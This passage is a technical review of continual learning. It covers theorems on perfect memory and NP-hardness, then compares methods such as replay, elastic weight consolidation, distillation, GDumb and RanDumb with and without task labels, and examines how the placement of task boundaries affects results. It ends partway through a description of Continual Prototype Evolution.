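#### Why an optimal learner needs perfect memory

Suppose a model has one weight, which can be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The values 2, 3 and 4 are good enough for task 1, and the learner chooses 3. The values 4 and 5 are good enough for task 2. Only 4 works for both tasks, but a learner that stored only its choice of 3 could not determine this. It would also have to store that 4 works for task 1 and 5 does not.

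Knoblauch and colleagues proved a general version of this. They group together weights that no permitted task could distinguish. A learner has perfect memory if it can reconstruct at least one member of every group whose weights are still good enough for all the tasks so far. This does not necessarily require keeping every old example. They show that an optimal learner has perfect memory if future tasks could single out any of these groups and the way the learner stores the remaining solutions meets some technical conditions.

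#### Computational hardness

The other main theorem is about computing time. Finding a point in the intersection of two sets is at least as hard as deciding whether they intersect. Knoblauch and colleagues show that optimal continual learning is NP-hard if the sets of good weights can take certain forms, including any polytope (a shape with flat sides). No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

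Their example is a linear model that must predict every training value to within an error of ε. Each training value gives two linear inequalities, and together these define a polytope. Linear programming can find a point that satisfies all the inequalities, or show that none exists, in polynomial time, so a learner that stored all the training data could solve this case efficiently. For linear models, any hardness has to come from storing the past in some other form. The example is thus weak evidence that even simple continual learning is computationally hard, though neural networks produce much more complicated sets of solutions.

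#### What the theorems imply for real methods

Both results concern guaranteed success on every permitted sequence of tasks. They do not show that a method must fail on a particular stream, or how much accuracy an approximate method must lose. Many NP-hard problems have fast approximate algorithms with guarantees, and Knoblauch and colleagues left open whether continual learning has them too. Training an ordinary neural network can also be NP-hard in the worst case, yet it works in practice.

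Knoblauch and colleagues use the memory theorem to explain why replay had outperformed regularisation in earlier experiments. A replay buffer lets the learner approximate the old tasks, while a weight penalty makes a strong assumption about where the sets of good weights overlap. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the theorem alone, because a buffer of 200 examples is also imperfect memory and the theorem does not rank methods with imperfect memory.

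Knoblauch and colleagues remark that their definitions and results can be adapted to models that receive the task label. However, if the label selects a separate network for each task, a new task restricts only its own network's weights. The learner can then solve each task separately and needs to keep only one good solution for each. This avoids the conflict between tasks that makes the general problem difficult, but it requires more parameters.

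### Theory for streams without task labels

A theory of data-incremental learning first needs a way to describe a stream that has no clear tasks. *Three types of incremental learning* treats each observation as a draw from a mixture of underlying distributions D_c, which it calls contexts:

observation i of experience t ~ Σ_c p_c(t, i) × D_c

Each weight p_c(t, i) is the probability of context c at that point in the stream. In a standard task-incremental experiment, one weight is 1 and the others are 0 until the task changes. In a gradual change, one weight falls as another rises. Contexts can return, and they can be continuous, such as the angle of a rotated digit. A data-incremental learner observes neither the context nor the weights. The formula describes the stream the learner faces but does not guarantee how well any method will perform.

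Recent work on such guarantees often still assumes that the data is divided into tasks. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) analyses a network that trains on K tasks for the same number of steps each. It bounds the gap between training and test error on an early task after the network has learned all the later ones. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning* (2025) gives bounds for replay that avoid the smoothness and convexity assumptions of some earlier theory. These bounds vary with how strongly the final model depends on the sequence of tasks. To apply either analysis to an unlabelled stream, one would first have to choose how to split it into tasks.

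Bayesian methods are another approach to streams without task boundaries. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* cites 2020 work by Lee and colleagues as one attempt.

In *Class Incremental Learning from First Principles*, Ashtekar, Zhu and Honavar (2025) argue that future methods should make explicit assumptions about how the data arise, because some aspects of the world stay the same as new tasks appear. This fits the results of Knoblauch and colleagues, whose theorems depend on allowing a very wide range of tasks. For a data-incremental stream, a useful assumption might limit how quickly the context weights can change or how long a context can be absent before it returns.

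## Experiments on the same data with and without task labels

The same sequence of classification tasks can test task-, domain- or class-incremental learning, depending on what the network must predict when tested. Researchers can therefore keep the images, their order and almost all of the network the same, and change only whether the network is given a task label. The earliest comparisons, from 2018 and 2019, used handwritten digits. In these, some methods that were nearly perfect with task labels did no better without them than simple fine-tuning. Later work with harder images and pretrained networks still found a gap between the setups, though its size varies a lot from method to method.

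### The first comparisons

Before these comparisons, published results for the same method often contradicted each other. For example, *Three scenarios for continual learning* (Van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) notes that elastic weight consolidation performed well in some papers and failed badly in others. Van de Ven and Tolias attributed much of the confusion to papers that used the same data but tested the network on different problems. They had introduced their three-way division of continual learning a year earlier, in *Generative replay with feedback connections as a general strategy for continual learning* (2018). Hsu, Liu and colleagues independently developed a similar division in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (2018).

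Hsu and colleagues used Split MNIST, which has five tasks of two digits each. Every method trained the same small network for four passes over each task, and the results are averages of ten runs. They also gave most methods the same amount of memory. The space a weight penalty needs for old weights and importance values can hold about 1,100 images for replay, or 4,400 if compressed.

With task labels, fine-tuning reached 93.5%, the online version of elastic weight consolidation 98.0% and replay 99.4%. In the class-incremental setup, which provides no task labels, the same three methods scored 19.7%, 19.8% and 90.8%. A network that recognises only the last two of the ten digits scores about 20%, so elastic weight consolidation preserved almost none of the earlier learning that this test measures.

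Even the 98.0% was weak evidence for the penalty. The 93.5% for fine-tuning came from using the Adam optimiser. When Hsu and colleagues switched to Adagrad, which takes smaller steps for weights that have already received large updates, fine-tuning reached 98.1% with task labels and roughly matched the penalty in the other two setups. Elastic weight consolidation also needs task boundaries to determine when to save its weights, but Adagrad does not.

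A harder dataset or a longer sequence can still make a task-incremental test difficult. Hsu and colleagues built a sequence of 78 two-class tasks from five datasets. Fine-tuning with Adam finished at 58% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Online elastic weight consolidation finished at 82% with the best penalty strength they tried and 61% with the worst.

The 2019 study ran each method 20 times and found the same pattern on Split MNIST. Elastic weight consolidation scored 98.6% with task labels, 64.0% in the domain-incremental setup and 20.0% in the class-incremental one. Replay with digits produced by a generative model scored 99.5%, 95.7% and 90.8% in the same three setups. Replay with real images outperformed every weight-penalty method in the class-incremental setup, even with only one stored example per class.

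Each of the ten tasks in permuted MNIST contains all ten digits, with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed way. The task label seemed to make almost no difference here, because elastic weight consolidation scored 94.7% with it and 94.3% in the domain-incremental setup, without it. Van de Ven and Tolias suspected that the label was entering the network in the wrong place, since it selected an output head but a shuffle of the pixels matters most in the early layers. When they used the label to switch off a different random set of hidden units for each task, fine-tuning improved from 81.8% to 90.4% and elastic weight consolidation from 94.7% to 96.9%. How much a task label helps therefore depends on how the network uses it.

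Weight penalties fail in the class-incremental setup, with an exception on Permuted MNIST. In the class-incremental version of Permuted MNIST, every combination of digit and shuffle is its own class, which makes 100 classes. Elastic weight consolidation scored 26% when Hsu and colleagues added outputs as new classes arrived, but 92% when the network had all 100 outputs from the start. The same change made no difference on Split MNIST, where the method stayed at 20%.

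### The 2022 comparison

Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias ran a larger comparison for *Three types of incremental learning*, adding CIFAR-100, a dataset of colour photographs. They used the following settings.

| | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 5 tasks of 2 classes | 10 tasks of 10 classes |
| Training images per class | about 6,000 | 500 |
| Network below the output layer | two layers of 400 units | five convolutional layers, then two layers of 2,000 units |
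| Training on each task | 2,000 updates with batches of 128 | 5,000 updates with batches of 256 |
| Images stored for replay | 100 per class | 100 per class |
| Runs of each experiment | 20 | 10 |

The convolutional layers were pretrained on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with different classes, and then frozen. Each run assigned the classes to tasks at random. The network had one head per task in the task-incremental setup and a single head in the other two. In all three setups, every method had task labels during training.

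The next table gives the final test accuracy in percent for the main kinds of method. The weight penalty method is elastic weight consolidation, the distillation method is learning without forgetting, and the replay method trains on stored images in the ordinary way.

| Method | MNIST, task-incremental | MNIST, domain-incremental | MNIST, class-incremental | CIFAR-100, task-incremental | CIFAR-100, domain-incremental | CIFAR-100, class-incremental |
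|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 | 61.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| Weight penalty | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 | 76.3 | 21.7 | 8.2 |
| Distillation | 99.6 | 71.2 | 21.9 | 78.6 | 29.5 | 25.6 |
| Replay | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 | 76.4 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| Joint training | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 78.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

The methods rank differently without task labels. On CIFAR-100 with labels, distillation comes first, and the weight penalty and replay are tied. Those results alone would be a good reason to avoid replay, since the other two methods store no images. Without labels, replay beats distillation by 12 points and the weight penalty by 29 in the class-incremental setup, and it also leads in the domain-incremental setup.

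Not all of the drop is forgetting. Joint training sees all the data together, so it has nothing to forget, yet its accuracy on CIFAR-100 falls from 78.8% to 49.8% when the network has to choose among 100 classes instead of 10. A fairer way to compare the setups is to ask how much of the distance between fine-tuning and joint training a method covers:

share recovered = (method − fine-tuning) / (joint training − fine-tuning)

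On CIFAR-100 this gives:

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight penalty | 86% | 11% | 1% |
| Distillation | 99% | 39% | 42% |
| Replay | 86% | 72% | 71% |

By this measure, replay loses a little of its effectiveness without task labels, distillation loses more than half, and the weight penalty loses nearly all.

Replay's success depended on storing real images and training on them directly. Replay with generated images did well on the digits but scored only 9.7% on class-incremental CIFAR-100, barely above fine-tuning. A version that regenerated the network's internal features instead of whole images reached 25.8%, about the same as distillation. A-GEM, which uses stored images only to block updates that would increase the loss on them, scored 20.4% with the same memory that gave ordinary replay 37.6%. That memory was also large,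 at 100 images per class, or a fifth of the CIFAR-100 training set.

The best class-incremental result on CIFAR-100 came from the generative classifier, which trains a separate model for each class. It stored no images and reached 46.8% accuracy, within three percentage points of joint training.

### GDumb: training only on the stored sample

*GDumb* (Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, 2020) tests whether replay wins because of its stored images by measuring how well those images work on their own. Its method, whose name stands for "greedy sampler and dumb learner", makes no attempt to learn continually. The sampler stores up to k examples and keeps the classes balanced. When the memory is full and an example of a new class arrives, the sampler discards a random example from the largest class. The learner does nothing until someone needs a prediction, then trains a new network on the stored examples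 alone.

GDumb ignores task labels and boundaries during training. If a test supplies a task label, the method applies a mask m to the network's class probabilities p:

prediction = the class y with the highest p(y) × m(y)

Here m(y) is 1 for the classes in the given task and 0 for all others. Without a task label, m(y) is 1 for every class, so the same trained network can be tested with or without task labels. Prabhu and colleagues report two nearly matched experiments on CIFAR-100, both using the same type of network and tasks of five classes. GDumb scored 62.1% with task labels and 27.5% without them, even though it stored more images in the experiment without labels (2,000 against 1,105).

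The table compares GDumb with published results for methods designed for each setup. "One pass" means that a method could train on each new example only once, unless it had stored that example.

| Setup | Data | Images stored by GDumb | GDumb | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-incremental, one pass | MNIST | 500 | 91.9 | 87.9 |
| Class-incremental, one pass | CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 61.3 | 49.3 |
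| Class-incremental, many passes | MNIST | 4,400 | 97.8 | 97.9 |
| Class-incremental, many passes | CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks | 2,000 | 24.1 | 46.9 |
| Task-incremental, many passes | MNIST | 4,400 | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| Task-incremental, many passes | TinyImageNet | 4,500 | 45.5 | 56.0 |
| Task-incremental, many passes | TinyImageNet | 9,000 | 57.3 | 56.0 |
| Task-incremental, one pass | CIFAR-100 | 1,105 | 60.3 | 68.5 |

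GDumb's clearest wins were in class-incremental learning with one pass over the data. With many passes, it matched the best methods on digits but had about half the accuracy of the best method on CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks. It did much better against the same methods when the split was different. Its task-incremental results were mixed. On CIFAR-100, it beat eight methods and lost to three. On TinyImageNet, the result depended on memory size, and GDumb used a different network from the other methods.

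When GDumb matches a specialised method, the benchmark gives no evidence that the specialised method kept anything useful from the data it discarded. In the MNIST experiments by Hsu and colleagues, replay trained on the whole stream as well as a memory of 4,400 compressed images, and reached 95.6%. GDumb reached 97.8% after training on only 4,400 images. The training procedures differed, so the margin means little, but the rest of the stream evidently wasn't needed for a high score. On CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks, however, the best methods did learn something that the stored sample couldn't supply. GDumb therefore helps identify which benchmarks require continual learning, and doesn't show that all of them are too easy.

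*Practical Recommendations for Replay-based Continual Learning Methods* (2022) argues that GDumb isn't a valid continual learning strategy because it has to retrain from scratch for each new task. This is a reasonable objection to using GDumb in practice, but it doesn't justify a benchmark on which GDumb wins, because a method that doesn't learn continually shouldn't get the best score on a test of continual learning.

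*Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024), co-written by all three creators of GDumb, makes a related criticism. It found that fixed random features of the raw pixels consistently outperformed the features that networks learned in online continual learning. The research group Precog's project page, *Random Representations for Continual Learning*, extends the criticism to pretrained models. In tests without stored examples, training only a linear classifier on the pretrained features beat most methods that continually adjusted the model.

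### Pretrained networks

A pretrained network already has useful features before the first task, so it may forget less as it learns new tasks. Its answers could still depend heavily on the task label, and two 2026 papers allow a direct comparison of results with and without that label.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Faber, Filus and Pawela (2026) used a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a large set of labelled photographs. They split each dataset into ten tasks and stored 500 images. The simplest version of their method penalises changes in the network's internal features for the stored images, but doesn't train the classifier on them.

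The other paper, *Continual Learning with Vision-Language Models via Semantic-Geometry Preservation* (2026), used CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with a list of class names, so it doesn't need a separate head for each task. *TASSO* (2026), which presents another method for CLIP, explains that in its own paired tests, a task label shortens the list to the names in that task.

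| Pretrained network and method | Dataset | With task labels | Without task labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, feature penalty | CIFAR-100 | 89.3 | 31.6 |
| Vision transformer, feature penalty | CUB-200 (bird species) | 75.0 | 37.9 |
| Vision transformer, feature penalty | ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions) | 84.3 | 33.8 |
| CLIP, geometry preservation | CIFAR-100 | 95.9 | 84.6 |
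| CLIP, geometry preservation | ImageNet-R | 95.2 | 84.8 |

The gap persists in both papers, at 37 to 58 points for the feature penalty, as large as many gaps in the older experiments, and 10 or 11 points for the CLIP method. Even the smaller gap is substantial, because the label cuts the error rate on CIFAR-100 from 15.4% to 4.1%. The two papers differ in both the pretrained model and the method, so they don't show which made the gap smaller.

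The results from Faber and colleagues also repeat the older finding about replay, since even with pretraining their classifier needed it to tell the classes apart. Adding training on the stored images to the feature penalty raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 without task labels from 31.6% to 71.0%. Also keeping reference copies from every earlier task boundary raised it to 78.5%.

Forgetting doesn't explain all of the remaining gap. CLIP with no further training scores 66.7% on CIFAR-100 when it has to choose among all 100 class names, and it can't have forgotten tasks it was never trained on.

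The gap also tends to grow as tasks accumulate. *PatchAdaNet* (2026) describes a method that learns new classes from unlabelled images. On CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, its accuracy without task labels fell from about 50% to between 15% and 20%, while its accuracy with task labels fluctuated between 45% and 65%.

### What stays the same when the label is removed

These experiments are good evidence that having a task label at test time helps a lot. They are weaker evidence about data-incremental learning, because the data still arrive in separate blocks, one per task.

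Van de Ven and Tolias acknowledged in 2019 that their three setups no longer apply without clear boundaries between tasks, and that the problem could then be much harder. The 2022 paper extended the definitions to streams without boundaries, but its experiments still presented the data in separate blocks.

The methods in those experiments made use of the blocks, including the ones that did well without test-time labels. In *Three types of incremental learning*, replay updated its memory after each task by choosing 100 random images from each new class. It also used the number of tasks so far, N, to balance old data against new:

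total loss = (1/N) × loss on new data + (1 − 1/N) × loss on replayed data

During the fifth task, for example, the replayed data had four times the weight of the new data. A data-incremental learner has no N to put into this formula. Replay can work without N by sampling the stream continuously and fixing the weights in advance, but the class-incremental scores in the table don't come from that version. Faber and colleagues' method also relies on boundaries, since it trains a new autoencoder at each one.

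Tuning is another advantage that a deployed learner would lack. For the 2019 comparison, van de Ven and Tolias ran the whole task sequence with a range of penalty strengths and chose the one with the best accuracy across the test sets of all tasks. They noted that this breaks the rule that a continual learner visits each task only once, but did it to give the methods competing with generative replay the best possible chance. The strengths they chose for elastic weight consolidation were several orders of magnitude larger than usual, which helps explain why earlier papers reported worse results for it on task-incremental Split MNIST.

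The difference between the columns also reflects how the networks were trained, so it doesn't measure the value of the test-time label alone. In the 2022 experiments, the task-incremental network trained only the head for the current task. The class-incremental network trained all its outputs, so every update on new classes also pushed down the outputs for old classes. The two networks therefore had different weights before the test began. GDumb avoids this problem because it applies its mask only at test time.

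An unlabelled stream may be no harder than a class-incremental benchmark. Old classes never return in these benchmarks, but they might in a real stream, and the new data would then partly replace replay.

### Task-incremental tests as controlled instruments

Many researchers have argued for moving away from task-incremental tests. Hsu and colleagues wanted more work on the other setups because real systems usually have little advance information about which task they face. Prabhu and colleagues said it is relatively impractical to know the task label. Li and colleagues focused their experiments on class-incremental learning for a similar reason.

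Task-incremental tests can measure how well a method uses what it learned on one task to help with another. Because the network always knows the task, researchers can study this transfer without errors in task inference affecting the results. *Exploiting Task Relationships in Continual Learning via Transferability-Aware Task Embeddings* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this setup in order to concentrate on methodology. The paper suggests that its method could work in other setups with an added module that infers the task.

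*Three types of incremental learning* gives the most developed version of this defence. It argues that task-incremental learning has a reputation as "easy" partly because researchers have set the bar too low. Beating fine-tuning proves little when training a separate network for each task would prevent forgetting completely. The paper therefore included a baseline that divided the available parameters among such networks. On Split CIFAR-100, each network had layers of 400 units instead of the usual 2,000, on top of the same frozen convolutional layers.

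The baseline of separate networks scored 76.8%, about the same as replay (76.4%) and elastic weight consolidation (76.3%). Only distillation (78.6%) and replay of internal features (79.1%) clearly beat it. Nearly every method succeeded by the usual standard of beating fine-tuning, which scored 61.4%, but most gained nothing from sharing a network between tasks.

The logic of this defence is sound, but the benchmarks are poorly suited to measuring transfer. Joint training beat separate networks by only 2 points on Split CIFAR-100 and 0.1 points on Split MNIST, which leaves very little transfer to measure. On CIFAR-100, the gap is small partly because all the networks shared the frozen convolutional layers, so even the separate networks already had much of what the tasks could share. Tasks where joint training has a large lead over separate networks would test transfer better.

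On Split CIFAR-100, distillation beat replay by 2 points with task labels but lost to it by 12 points in the class-incremental setup. A good result with task labels therefore doesn't show which method to use when the task is unknown.

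## Experiments that move or remove the boundaries between tasks

The comparisons with and without task labels kept the tasks fixed. A real data stream usually has no tasks until someone divides it, and where they divide it can change which method looks best even if the data and the model stay the same.

### One stream of network traffic, cut three ways

In *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026) tested this on 40 weeks of network traffic from a Czech internet provider for universities. A small transformer used the previous two days of data to predict the average connection duration at each of 100 internet addresses for the next ten minutes. They cut the stream into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days, giving about 31, 9 or 6 tasks. The model trained on each task until its error on held-out data stopped falling, then moved on to the next.

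The table gives the mean squared error, multiplied by 1,000, and the forgetting, measured as the rise in error on a past task from its lowest earlier value. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Error, 9 days | Error, 30 days | Error, 44 days | Forgetting, 9 days | Forgetting, 30 days | Forgetting, 44 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 12.58 | 10.58 | 30.38 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 5.71 |
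| Elastic weight consolidation | 13.43 | 10.77 | 26.95 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.27 |
| Learning without forgetting | 12.57 | 10.52 | 27.04 | 0.07 | 0.10 | −0.54 |
| Replay | 13.04 | 10.88 | 30.88 | 0.20 | −0.01 | 2.15 |

At 44 days, fine-tuning forgets a lot, with an error of 30.38 against 26.95 for elastic weight consolidation. At 30 days the two nearly tie, at 10.58 and 10.77, so someone who tried only that split could reasonably conclude that the model needs no protection against forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation ranks last at 9 days and first at 44. Replay, which did so well in the class-incremental experiments, comes last at both 30 and 44 days. Forecasting has no new classes to confuse with old ones, so replay's main advantage in those experiments doesn't apply.

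Comparisons between splits are less reliable than comparisons between methods on the same split. Filat and colleagues divided each target by the largest value in that task's training data, so the same traffic can have a different scale in a 9-day task and a 44-day task. The jump from 10.58 to 30.38 therefore doesn't mean that the forecasts became three times worse. All four methods share the same scale within a split, so this problem doesn't affect the change in ranking. The table doesn't report the spread across repeated runs. The difference between 12.57 and 12.58 means nothing, and it is hard to know how far to trust the gap of 3.4 at 44 days. The experiment also covers only one kind of data.

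The split affected training as well as measurement. With longer tasks, the model could make repeated passes over more data before moving on, and elastic weight consolidation saved the model's weights less often. The experiment can't separate these effects from the effect of measuring forgetting over different periods.

### Checking a split before training

Filat and colleagues also propose a way to check a split without training a model. Their measure, boundary-profile sensitivity, estimates how much the sequence of tasks would change if the boundaries moved slightly. The calculation works like this:

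1. Measure how much the data differ between each pair of neighbouring tasks. Filat and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.
2. Do the same for pairs of tasks that are further apart, which shows whether old patterns return.
3. Move each boundary at random by up to one day and repeat the first two steps.
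4. Compare the distances before and after the move. If the neighbouring distances differ by D_near overall and the longer-range ones by D_far, the total change is √(½ D_near² + ½ D_far²).
5. Average this total over the random moves.

A high value means that the split is sensitive to where the boundary falls. If traffic jumps on day 30, for example, a boundary on that day produces two very different tasks. A boundary a day later puts some of the new traffic in the first task, which makes the two look more alike.

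The sensitivity was 0.12 for 9-day tasks, 0.08 for 30-day tasks and 0.06 for 44-day tasks. The order stayed the same when Filat and colleagues shifted all the boundaries by two days. Some of this pattern follows from task length alone, because one day is a ninth of the shortest task but only a forty-fourth of the longest.

The measure also did not predict the most important result. The 44-day split had the lowest sensitivity, but also the largest errors and the largest gap between methods. Filat and colleagues also used the formula in step 4 to compare the three splits with one another. The 30-day and 44-day splits were the most similar pair, yet their errors differed the most. Filat and colleagues say that structural differences between splits predict how much the results will vary, but these three splits don't support that. The measure is better suited to showing whether a split depends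 on the exact placement of its boundaries.

### A stream with a controllable rate of change

Unlike network traffic, the data stream in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* (Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues, 2026) is artificial, so the researchers control how it changes. A small "teacher" network turns random inputs into outputs, and a larger "student" network learns to reproduce them. The teacher's weights move smoothly along a fixed path, so the correct answers change gradually and the stream has no natural boundaries. The student trains with no protection against forgetting, and the researchers then test it on the answers the teacher gave at each point along the path.

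They first varied the size of the tasks by stopping the teacher at 5, 10 or 50 evenly spaced points. The total was always 10,000 training examples, so each task had 2,000, 1,000 or 200, and the student went over each task ten times. With more, smaller tasks, the student made larger errors on the parts of the path that differed most from the end, but smaller errors on the parts that resembled the end, even if it had learned them much earlier. The number of tasks changed which knowledge the student kept, and a single average would hide this.

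Changing the number of tasks also changes the data somewhat. The student learns from the teacher at only 5 positions when there are 5 tasks, and at 50 when there are 50. The stream with 50 tasks is smoother and more varied, so part of the difference in results may come from the data.

The other experiments used 50 tasks and varied the stream more directly. Reversing the order of the tasks also reversed the pattern of errors along the path. Shuffling them removed any relation between a task's position on the path and how well the student remembered it. Moving the teacher a greater distance raised the final error across all the tasks. Changes to the teacher's output layer caused more forgetting than changes to its earlier layers. Each result is an average over five students with different starting weights. All the students were small networks, and Korte and colleagues leave tests on standard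 benchmarks to future work.

### Which measurements should depend on the split

Korte and colleagues use these ideas to predict which measurements should change when the boundaries move. If the learner's updates don't use the boundaries, moving them can't change the trained model, so its loss and accuracy on any particular example must stay the same. Backward transfer and forgetting can still change, because they compare the final model with the model at the end of each task, and the boundaries determine when each task ends.

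In the earlier worked example, merging four tasks into two raised forgetting but left average accuracy unchanged. Merging tasks of different sizes can change average accuracy too, because that metric weights every task equally regardless of how many examples the task contains.

Korte and colleagues cite the network-traffic results as consistent with their prediction, but those results don't test it properly. Even fine-tuning's average error changed with the split, because the task length determined how long the model trained on each part of the stream and how Filat and colleagues scaled the targets. A direct test would be to train a model in a single pass with no boundaries, save copies along the way, and then calculate forgetting for several splits of the same run. The first half of the prediction is close to a logical certainty, so the test would mainly show how much the forgetting scores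 change on real data.

When a method uses task boundaries, as elastic weight consolidation and learning without forgetting do, moving them can change the model itself. Korte and colleagues consider replay the most sensitive to such moves, because where the boundaries fall can determine which examples enter the buffer. This is true of a buffer divided by task, but not of one filled by reservoir sampling.

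### Regrouping the same classes

In image classification, changing how the data is split into tasks usually changes which classes arrive together. Li and colleagues tested the effect of this with LibContinual on five datasets of photographs, digits, letters and clothing. They first treated each dataset as a separate task. They then pooled the classes from all five, shuffled them and divided them into new tasks, so that a single task could contain dogs, aeroplanes and the digit 7.

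The table shows the final accuracy in percent for 8 of the 20 methods tested. A prompt here is a small set of learned vectors added to the input of a frozen pretrained network.

| Method | Main technique | One dataset per task | Classes mixed at random | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RanPAC | Pretrained network with random projection | 87.1 | 58.0 | −29.1 |
| DualPrompt | Pretrained network with prompts | 73.5 | 52.8 | −20.7 |
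| WA | Replay | 83.6 | 71.5 | −12.1 |
| ER-ACE | Replay | 85.9 | 82.7 | −3.2 |
| iCaRL | Replay | 81.2 | 81.8 | +0.6 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Weight penalty | 26.2 | 28.7 | +2.5 |
| Learning without forgetting | Distillation | 39.8 | 54.9 | +15.1 |
| MoE-Adapter4CL | Pretrained network with several expert modules | 52.9 | 76.8 | +23.8 |

RanPAC falls from second place among the 20 methods to eleventh, while MoE-Adapter4CL rises from near the bottom to sixth. Some replay methods barely change, but WA loses 12 points, so storing images doesn't guarantee a stable result. Results also vary more between runs when the classes are mixed, with standard deviations of up to 10 points, which makes the smaller changes uncertain, though not the largest ones.

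Li and colleagues think the prompt methods exploit what the classes in a task have in common. If a task contains only digits, a prompt can adapt the network to digits, but no single adaptation suits both digits and dogs. This seems reasonable for prompts, but their explanation for RanPAC is less convincing. They blame its fixed random projection, but a fixed projection treats an image the same way whichever task it arrives in. RanPAC also fine-tunes its network on the first task, so a change in that task's classes could affect everything that follows.

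In *Versatile Incremental Learning*, Park, Lee and Park found similar changes when they divided datasets by class, by domain or by a random mixture of the two. One of their datasets, CORe50, has 50 classes of objects in 11 domains. When each task was a new domain, a method called S-Prompts reached 86.5%, ahead of every other existing method they tested. With the random mixture, it reached only 52.9%, far behind another method, LAE, at 77.1%. But the number of tasks also rose from 8 to 40, so the mixture may not explain the whole drop.

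#### One class per task

The finest possible split by class puts each class in its own task. *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* tested this with pretrained networks that started with two classes and then added one class at a time. Most prompt-based methods collapsed, some to an accuracy below 2% on a dataset of bird species. A simple classifier on the same kind of frozen pretrained features reached 88.5%. In LibContinual's standard runs, with ten classes per task, three well-known prompt methods scored between 82% and 86% on CIFAR-100.

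The paper suggests that a prompt learns features that remain useful for later tasks when it is trained on many classes, and learns less when it is trained on one or two because there is little to distinguish. The experiment kept each method's original training settings, which the method's designers had chosen for larger tasks. Better settings might prevent some of the collapse, but a method that needs retuning for every task size would be hard to use on a stream without defined tasks.

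The simple classifier avoids this problem. Its version for networks without pretraining, called RanDumb, uses a fixed random function φ to turn the pixels of an image x into features. It keeps a running mean μ_c of the features for each class c, and a running estimate S of how the features vary together. It then chooses the class with the smallest value of

(φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

RanDumb measures the distance from an image to each class mean, adjusting for features that vary a lot or vary together. The means and the adjustment depend on which examples have arrived, not on how they are grouped into tasks, so RanDumb scores 28.6% on CIFAR-100 whether the split has 10, 20, 50 or 100 tasks. With 100 tasks and a single pass over the data, ordinary replay with 500 stored images scored 12.5%, and elastic weight consolidation scored 1.0%, no better than guessing.

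RanDumb is completely insensitive to how the data is split into tasks because it doesn't learn any features. On CIFAR-10, it reached 55.6%, while one pass of ordinary training on shuffled data reached 74.2%. The same training reached 33.0% on CIFAR-100.

### Detecting when to consolidate

A network that does learn its features needs another way to cope without boundaries. A regularisation method, for example, must still decide when to save its weights and importance values. Aljundi and colleagues use the training loss to decide. Their system builds on Memory Aware Synapses, a method similar to elastic weight consolidation that rates each weight by how strongly the network's output responds to a small change in it. The system works as follows:

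1. Track the mean and variance of the loss over a short window of recent updates.
2. If both fall below set limits, treat this as a plateau, where the network has learned the current data. Save the weights and calculate their importance, using the buffer of difficult examples.
3. Average the new importance values with all the earlier ones.
4. Wait until the mean loss rises more than one standard deviation above its level at the plateau, which suggests that the data have changed. Then start looking for the next plateau.

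The fourth step stops the system from saving repeatedly during a long period with little change.

In one experiment, a network learned to tell actors apart by watching six episodes of *The Big Bang Theory* in order. Without the weight penalty, its accuracy rose at first but started to fall after the third episode. With the penalty, accuracy kept rising and ended level with that of a network that saw the same data once in shuffled order. Repeated training on shuffled data did only about 8% better. On *Breaking Bad*, where lighting and locations varied more, the penalty improved accuracy by up to 100% over the same training without it.

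The advantage was smaller when the system had to create its own training signal by assuming that two faces in the same image belonged to different people. Few scenes in the middle episodes showed two faces, and the penalty only started to help in the last episode. In another test, a simulated drone learned to avoid obstacles in four corridors, one after another. With plain online training, the drone tended to forget the earlier corridors, and the penalty reduced this forgetting.

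These experiments compare the penalty with no penalty and with shuffled training, but not with the same penalty given known boundaries, so they can't show how much accuracy the system loses by having to detect changes. Aljundi and colleagues also found that the benefit shrank as the stream became more like shuffled data, and that the penalty sometimes slowed the learning of new material. Someone still has to choose the limits in step 2, and as Korte and colleagues point out, different detection rules would find different boundaries in the same stream.

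#### Whether the boundaries help

Two 2026 papers reach different conclusions about whether boundary information is useful when the boundaries are blurred. Both use a type of stream called Si-Blurry. As *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* explains, the classes are first divided at random into two groups. Each class in the first group appears in only one task. For the second group, a set proportion of the examples is scattered at random across all the tasks, so old and new classes overlap.

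*FlyPrompt* (2026), which adds small expert modules to a pretrained network, compared starting experts at task switches with starting them by a rule that used no task information. The switch signals gave no measurable benefit. *LargeMonitor* detects boundaries and, after each one, temporarily changes how many updates the learner makes on each batch, which it reports improved replay. The two results are compatible, because knowing that the data have just changed may be more useful for deciding how many updates to make than for deciding which module to train.

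### Hidden boundaries and tasks of unequal length

De Lange and Tuytelaars tested their own method for data-incremental learning, Continual Prototype Evolution (CoPE), on streams that hide the boundaries from the learner. The network turns each image into a point in a space of learned features. Each class has a prototype, which approximates the average position of its images, and the network chooses the class with the nearest prototype. After each batch, the learner updates the prototype p of every class in the batch:

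p ← αp + (1 − α)p̄

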